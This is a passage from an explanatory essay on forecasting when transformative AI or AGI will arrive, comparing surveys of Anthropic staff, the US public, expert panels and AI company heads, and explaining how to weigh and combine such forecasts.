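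*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the wording of the first question. Respondents had to choose when AI would be able to "independently make a scientific discovery important enough to win a Nobel Prize", whether or not anyone would use it for that. Among US adults, 12% thought AI could already do this and 40% thought it never would. As in Sweden, a large part of the public rules out the event rather than expecting it late.

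The figures for staff and the public are not fully comparable. Park (2026) explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, that the US adults could answer "not sure" and that the economists excluded those answers, which removed between 12% and 21% of respondents depending on the question. If 20% were unsure about the Nobel question, about 31% of all adults expected such a discovery by 2030. Staff could not answer "not sure", although they could skip a question. The economists weighted the public's answers to match the adult population but did not weight the staff's. These differences could not account for the gap between the public's 39% and the staff's 91%.

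The pollsters repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, and the share had risen from 39% to 44%. AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem that month, which may have changed some minds.

The economists also ran each person's answers through Anthropic's model of the economy to estimate the growth they implied. The median implied growth in American output in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Even growth at the staff's median would not be enough for Ana to win her bet on world output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it grew by 17% and everyone else by 3%, the world would grow by about 6.5%.

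### What the two groups disagree about

Staff and the public held similar views of what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the increase was about the same in each group. According to Park, the researchers conclude that the two groups have different experience of AI's abilities but don't seem to have different theories of the labour market.

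This makes it unlikely that the disagreement arises because the public hasn't noticed how good AI has become. Two people can agree on how capable AI is today and still make forecasts that are decades apart if one expects linear progress and the other expects exponential progress.

But observers agree only about what AI can do, and they disagree about how much it helps today. About 30% of US adults expect AI to save no time on a task that suits it. When the economists broke down the gap in implied growth, beliefs about time saved contributed the most. This is encouraging because people can settle that dispute by timing tasks done with today's AI, while they can't yet test a forecast of a Nobel-level discovery in 2030.

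Americans also expect AI to do less of their own work than of similar work in general. Korinek and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery. Judging by those answers, the median person in an office or professional job expects AI to be capable of 71% of such work by 2030. When asked directly about their own working hours, the median person in these jobs answers 27%. The lower figure may be more accurate, because people know the difficult parts of their work that a list of tasks leaves out. But they may also find it hard to imagine a machine doing their job. Either explanation could apply to the physicists who laughed at the idea that AI could soon do their jobs.

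### Hiring, daily use and money

Three things could make Anthropic's staff expect so much more than the public, and they have very different implications for who is right.

People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to apply to a company that builds it. The odds of belief are 91 to 9 among Anthropic's staff and 39 to 61 among the public, so for hiring alone to explain the difference, believers would have to be about 16 times as likely as others to end up at the company. But Anthropic doesn't recruit from the public at large. If 70% of the engineers and researchers it might hire already expected such discoveries, a factor of about four would be enough. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, writes that the company built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. Someone who thinks powerful AI is a century away has little reason to join on those grounds.

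Staff also use AI far more than most people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that the employees' output rose as they took up new tools. To this extent, the staff's expectations rest on evidence that most outsiders lack, so outsiders should give them some weight.

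It is still evidence from an unusual workplace. Anthropic has rebuilt its work around AI, and most hospitals and building firms have not. An Anthropic employee is well placed to judge how fast the models improve, but much less able to judge how soon a hospital will benefit.

Money is another possible explanation for the staff's forecasts. According to Nolan, Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion, and its culture clash involves "IPO hopefuls", people who hoped to gain from its stock-market flotation. Anyone with shares in an AI company has a reason to hope that AI will advance quickly, and that hope can bias their forecasts. But such a bias should also make staff overrate today's models, and on the whole they rated them much as the public did. This is evidence against money as the main explanation, but it isn't decisive, because wishful thinking can affect forecasts for 2030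 more easily than ratings of models that anyone can try now.

Anthropic could separate these explanations by polling new employees on their first day and again six months later. If hiring explains the gap, newcomers should already agree with their colleagues on the first day. If daily use explains it, they should start closer to the public and then move toward their colleagues' views. To isolate the effect of money, the company could compare people who do similar work but own very different amounts of stock.

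### Explaining a belief does not refute it

If a better survey did find that older people expect transformative AI later, it would show only that the age groups differ, not why. A young enthusiast might conclude that older people are slow to learn, while an old sceptic might conclude that younger people are too optimistic because they have never seen a boom collapse. The survey would support both conclusions equally well.

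Learning why someone holds a belief can still be useful, since it helps to decide how much weight their opinion deserves. Say a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2035 a 30% chance and then hears a respected veteran say that it won't happen. If the veteran would say this 80% of the time when it isn't coming and 40% of the time when it is, the forecaster should come down to about 18%:

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.18

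The forecaster then discovers that the veteran has dismissed every new technology since 1980 and would have said the same thing 80% of the time in either case. The opinion now carries no information, so the estimate should go back to 30%. It should not rise to 40%, because discrediting an argument against short timelines only removes a reason for doubt. The same reasoning applies to a sceptic who discovers that an enthusiast owns shares in an AI company.

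An age bias could justify adjusting forecasts if someone had measured it. If people over 60 had reliably given dates ten years too late, a forecaster could subtract ten years from their next estimate. Measuring the bias would take a record of many forecasts by people of known ages, checked against what happened. Panels such as LEAP could build one for short-range questions, but there can be no such record for transformative AI.

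Forecasters can check their own views more easily than anyone else's. Ana could write down her reasons for 40% and mark the ones that someone 40 years older, with a different employer, could verify. She can document "Agents now do in an hour what took my team a week", but she would have to turn "It feels as if everything is speeding up" into a measurable rate before marking it. She then estimates the chance again using only the marked reasons. If it falls to 15%, most of her forecast depended on her own circumstances, and she should look for better evidence before betting on it. Ben should do the same with his 5%, where the suspect reason might be that people have been promising transformative AI all his life.

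The gap between 71% and 27% is a reason for a second check. An accountant who thinks AI will soon handle most office work, but only a quarter of an accountant's hours, could list the tasks that make up the difference, give them to a current AI system for a week, and have a colleague judge the results. Someone at an AI company could ask a nurse or a site manager how much of last week's work any model could have done.

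## Weigh other forecasts and combine the evidence

Ana and Ben can also use forecasts from thousands of other people, some of whom know things that Ana and Ben don't. But these forecasts describe different milestones, come from different years and usually reach the public as a single date. Before combining them, a forecaster has to convert each into the same quantity, which here is the chance that AGI, by LEAP's definition, exists by the end of 2035.

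### From LEAP's 2050 to a chance for 2035

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the LEAP panel, whose experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It asked panellists how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and when they expected this if it happens at all. As before, AGI means AI on the market that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

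The date of 2050 therefore ignores the one in five chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Multiplying by 0.8 puts that chance back.

| By the year | Experts' chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' overall median is about 2057.

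The year 2035 comes before the first date in the table. If the overall chance rises in a straight line from zero at the end of 2026 to 20% at the end of 2039, it is 14% at the end of 2035. A curve that starts slowly and roughly fits all three dates gives a figure closer to 10%. A fair compromise is 12%.

Strictly speaking, medians don't multiply like this. Suppose three panellists give 60%, 80% and 95% for AGI before 2100, and 10%, 25% and 60% for its arrival by 2039 if it comes. The medians are 80% and 25%, and their product is 20%. But the true median depends on who gave which answers:

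- If the answers pair up as 80% with 10%, 60% with 25%, and 95% with 60%, the overall chances are 8%, 15% and 57%, with a median of 15%.
- If they pair up as 60% with 10%, 95% with 25%, and 80% with 60%, the overall chances are 6%, 24% and 48%, with a median of 24%.

The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panellist's two answers and then taking the median of the products. Until it does, the 20% figure for 2039 could easily be off by several points.

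The panel's other answers suggest that its forecast is already somewhat out of date. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings away from that, which would take until early 2027 at seven months per doubling and until autumn 2027 at twelve. Panellists who expected AGI late because they expected slow progress on such tasks should now bring their dates forward, but those who doubt that such tasks have much to do with real jobs have less reason to do so.

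The panellists' forecasts had also changed very little over the previous nine months. The institute first asked in the summer of 2025 how high AI would rank on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the 264 stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

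### Many answers from one survey

The ESPAI has a longer history than LEAP. The table gives the year by which researchers collectively saw a 50% chance of HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also includes *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which separately surveyed researchers in 2019 about a very similar milestone.

| Year of survey | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
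| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2019 (separate survey) | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The preliminary *2022 AI expert survey results* gave 2059, and later publications give 2060. So the forecast date hardly changed over six years, then became 13 years earlier over the next year, after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Forecasts shifted considerably even in the years that seemed stable. Some of the 2016 respondents also took the 2019 survey, and after three more years of progress, their collective date had moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076.

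AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it 21 months later, in September 2026. That month, OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, the median respondent had not expected AI to solve a problem that hard until about 2054.

The published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers and how they average the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tests how much each step affects the dates.

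The choice of curve badly distorts some individual answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance of reaching a milestone within 150 years, which the fitted curve changed to 99.98%. But using curves that pass exactly through all three points hardly changed the overall result.

The method of averaging matters much more. Adamczewski used the median of the curves instead of the mean, and gave equal weight to the questions about tasks and about occupations.

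| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 in the second row is Adamczewski's figure, slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. He says he chose the median for convenience and has very little confidence that it is better than the mean. The mean gives more probability to early dates because a minority of respondents give high chances while most give chances near zero.

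For a forecast about 2035, the raw answers are more useful than any of these curves. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, including 2033 and 2043, and drawing a straight line between those two points gives an estimate for 2035.

| Question | Median answer for 2035 | Mean answer for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, respondents supply chances | 14% | 22% |
| Every task, respondents supply years | 29% | |
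| Every occupation, respondents supply chances | under 1% | 7% |

The cell is blank because a few enormous answers make an average of the years meaningless. Among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median wait was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years.

This one survey therefore supports probabilities from under 1% to 29% for 2035. The range comes partly from the wording effects described earlier and partly from the choice between mean and median. Most readers see only the earlier of the survey's two main dates. Of the seven articles Adamczewski found that cited either date, six gave only the earlier one, which is for tasks.

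The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Katja Grace describes several precautions in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, including paying respondents and saying in the invitation only that the survey concerned the future of AI progress. The only large imbalance her team found that bears on dates has the opposite effect. People who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a fully representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. The team could check only characteristics it could look up, such as where people had studied, so it couldn't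 test for optimism.

Grace nevertheless treats the forecasts as rough estimates. Researchers know how to build AI systems, but only about a tenth of the respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

### Company heads and forecasting sites

The people who run AI companies give much earlier dates. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports three forecasts by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three.

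Some of that change is just the passing of time. The midpoint of three to five years from June 2026 is June 2030, and the midpoint of two to three years from October 2026 is April 2029. So Hassabis moved his date about 14 months earlier in four months.

He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that he expects it to reason consistently and propose original ideas in ways that today's models don't. In June he predicted that its effect would be ten times as large as the industrial revolution's and ten times as fast. Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman say that AGI is already here, so they must mean something much weaker.

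Dario Amodei comes closest to giving a probability. In February 2025 he wrote that AI amounting to a country of geniuses in a data centre would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ord cites an average wait of about five years from the forecasting site Metaculus, which would end in about 2030 or 2031. We can infer little from that average about the chance by 2035, because the site's users together spread their probability over a very wide range of years.

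Company heads see unreleased models and internal results, so their opinions draw on information that outsiders lack. They also have reasons to give early dates, which attract investors and staff. Changes in a person's date can help separate inside knowledge from incentives. Hassabis had much the same reasons to sound optimistic in April as in October, so his move to an earlier date is probably better evidence than the date itself. But his incentives may have grown too, since his rivals were also announcing faster progress.

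Another approach is to adjust the dates for past errors. Todd's rule allows such predictions up to three times as long to come true, which would extend two to three years to as much as six to nine, or late 2032 to late 2035. Even when stretched this far, Hassabis's forecast falls just inside the period. But the rule comes from predictions about the next few months, so it may understate the delay for something as large as AGI.

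Expert panels don't have a company's financial stake in AI, but they also make mistakes. The first LEAP report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), noted that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of the company leaders' warnings. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI announced its solution to one of these problems ten months after the report appeared.

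### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Suppose a forecaster trusts two sources equally. One gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2035, which is close to the LEAP figure, and the other gives 95%, a reasonable reading of "almost certainly". The simple average is 55%.

The alternative is to average the odds. A chance of 15% means odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and 95% means odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19. Odds combine by multiplication, so the right average is the geometric mean:

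√(0.176 × 19) ≈ 1.83, and 1.83/(1 + 1.83) ≈ 65%

The result is higher because 95% is the more extreme opinion. It means odds of 19 to 1 in favour, while 15% is less than 6 to 1 against.

An example from Adamczewski shows that a large relative difference between low forecasts barely affects the average probability. If two people say 1% and 10%, the average probability is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the first person's forecast is tenfold lower, at 0.1%, the average probability falls only to 5.05%, while the odds method gives 1.0%.

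Whether to ignore an extreme forecast depends on whether the forecaster has good grounds for it. A geologist who puts the chance of an eruption at 0.1% probably has. Few people can distinguish 1% from 0.1% for AGI by 2035, and someone who says 0.1% may only mean "no". A single answer of 0% makes the combined odds zero, regardless of the other answers. So many ESPAI respondents gave 0% or 100% that Adamczewski could not use the odds method without first altering their answers.

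Simple averaging is safer for forecasts about AGI because confident people have often been wrong about it. The odds method suits a small group of forecasters with good records who choose their extreme numbers carefully.

### Evidence that several forecasters share

Neither method accounts for where the forecasters got their opinions. Suppose two people both start at 10%, and both read a METR report that is four times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. Each moves to 31%. Together they know no more than either does alone, so 31% is also the right combined forecast.

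Now suppose they learned different things. One read the report, and the other spent a year watching AI take over the work of a law firm, which was equally strong evidence. Each is again at 31%, so averaging their forecasts gives 31%. But someone who knew both facts would multiply the starting odds by 16 and reach 64%. Averages are therefore too close to the starting probability when forecasters have separate evidence, and about right when they share it.

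AI forecasters rely mostly on the same evidence, such as METR's charts and a few surveys, so ten similar forecasts may contain little more information than two.

Repetition in print is easier to spot. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports the same date as 澎湃新闻 and InternetUA, but all three are reporting Hassabis's opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the results of the 18-person pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which makes them more prominent but adds no evidence for them.

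Checking a forecast's date helps avoid another kind of double counting. A forecast already reflects what its maker knew at the time, so only later evidence should change it. For example, someone who starts from the spring LEAP figures can treat METR's November report on Anthropic as new evidence. Lifland and colleagues already moved their dates because of that report, so adjusting their November forecast for it would count it twice.

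Later events can also overlap. AI's mathematical results in the autumn and the faster progress that METR measured may both come from the same improvement in models. A forecaster who gives each a strength of 3 should not automatically multiply the odds by 9. It is better to ask how surprising the second would have been to someone who already knew about the first. If it would hardly have surprised them, the combined strength is only a little over 3.

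The passing of time is also evidence. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts by January 2029 and a 76% chance that it would by January 2037. If no such AI exists by January 2029, the chance by 2037 becomes (76 − 28)/(100 − 28), or 67%. The delay should lower his 2037 forecast by only nine points, unless he also learns something about why it happened.

### One forecast with two sets of weights

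We can combine the four forecasts below into a single estimate of the chance that AGI, as LEAP defines it, will exist by the end of 2035. The 95% for the company heads is an assumption, because only Amodei has said anything close to it.

| Source and date | Chance by the end of 2035 | Weight if panels deserve most trust | Weight if people close to the technology do |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 12% | 60% | 20% |
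| Erdil, April 2025 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | 70% | 15% | 40% |
| Company heads, taken at their word | 95% | 5% | 20% |
| **Weighted average** | | **28%** | **55%** |

The milestones don't match exactly. Erdil's requires AI to do everything a remote worker can, which is harder than LEAP's. Kokotajlo's requires AI to match the top experts but doesn't require it to be for sale. Correcting for these differences would probably raise Erdil's figure and could raise or lower Kokotajlo's.

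Changing one thing at a time shows how much each judgement matters.

| Change | Panel-heavy weights | Insider-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 55% |
| Average the odds instead of the probabilities | 25% | 59% |
| Convert LEAP's answers to 9% | 27% | 55% |
| Convert LEAP's answers to 14% | 30% | 56% |
| Leave out the company heads | 25% | 46% |
| Raise Kokotajlo's chance to 90% for the news since his forecast | 31% | 63% |
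| Triple the LEAP experts' odds for the news since May | 39% | 59% |

The choice of weights changes the estimate by up to 27 points, and no other choice changes it by more than about 10. Two people could accept every number in the first table and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of two because one trusts panels and the other trusts insiders. The averaging method, which takes up much of the technical literature, changes the estimate by only three or four points here.

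Past forecasts help somewhat in choosing the weights. Over the past two years, people who follow AI closely have predicted test scores well, while panels have predicted slower progress than occurred, which favours the insiders. But LEAP's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including much messy work that tests don't measure, and predictions that AI would soon take over whole jobs have done badly. Someone who can't choose between the two sets of weights could average the results, which gives about 42%.

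That is close to Ana's 40%, but she shouldn't use it to justify her bet with Ben, which is about world output growing by 10% in a year. If AGI has a 42% chance of arriving by 2035, and such growth follows before the deadline half the time, she has a 21% chance of winning this way. AI short of AGI might also produce the growth, which would raise her chance somewhat. With the insider-heavy weights, also requiring the growth lowers the estimate from 55% to 28%, as large a change as the one between the two sets of weights.

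### Ord's case for a wide range

A weighted average still hides how spread out the opinions are. Ord argues in his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* that this spread is the most important thing about them. He thinks people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones.

Ord gives two reasons for keeping a wide range of dates. First, well-informed people disagree by decades, and many of them come from different fields with different evidence. A forecaster with a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that any of the others sees the matter more clearly, and nobody has good grounds for that. Second, most of these people are individually uncertain. Ord shows forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a great deal. The leading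 estimates that Epoch AI collected that year each had at least 50 years between their 10% and 90% dates.

The first LEAP report supports both points. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the rest came from disagreement between experts.

A sceptic can reply that some of the disagreement comes from forecasting different events. When one person forecasts automated research and another forecasts a changed economy, their dates should differ, and putting them on one curve makes the uncertainty look larger than it is. The argument also treats the forecasters as equally well informed. METR's report of acceleration appeared after Ord wrote. If its evidence holds up, people who took it into account deserve more weight than people who answered in 2023, and the range should narrow.

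Neither objection justifies a narrow range yet. Even Lifland and colleagues, who predict some of the earliest dates, assign substantial probability to later years.

Ord thinks a wide range of possible dates doesn't let people choose whichever one they like. He compares someone who does so to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also thinks people can't wait until the date becomes clear, because by then it will be too late to do much.

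A wide range can make some decisions easier. Ord once thought there was no time to write another book about AI, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep roughly 80% of its value. For someone who put the chance at 60%, the book would keep only 40%, but they might still write it if it would otherwise be worth three times as much as anything they could finish in a year.
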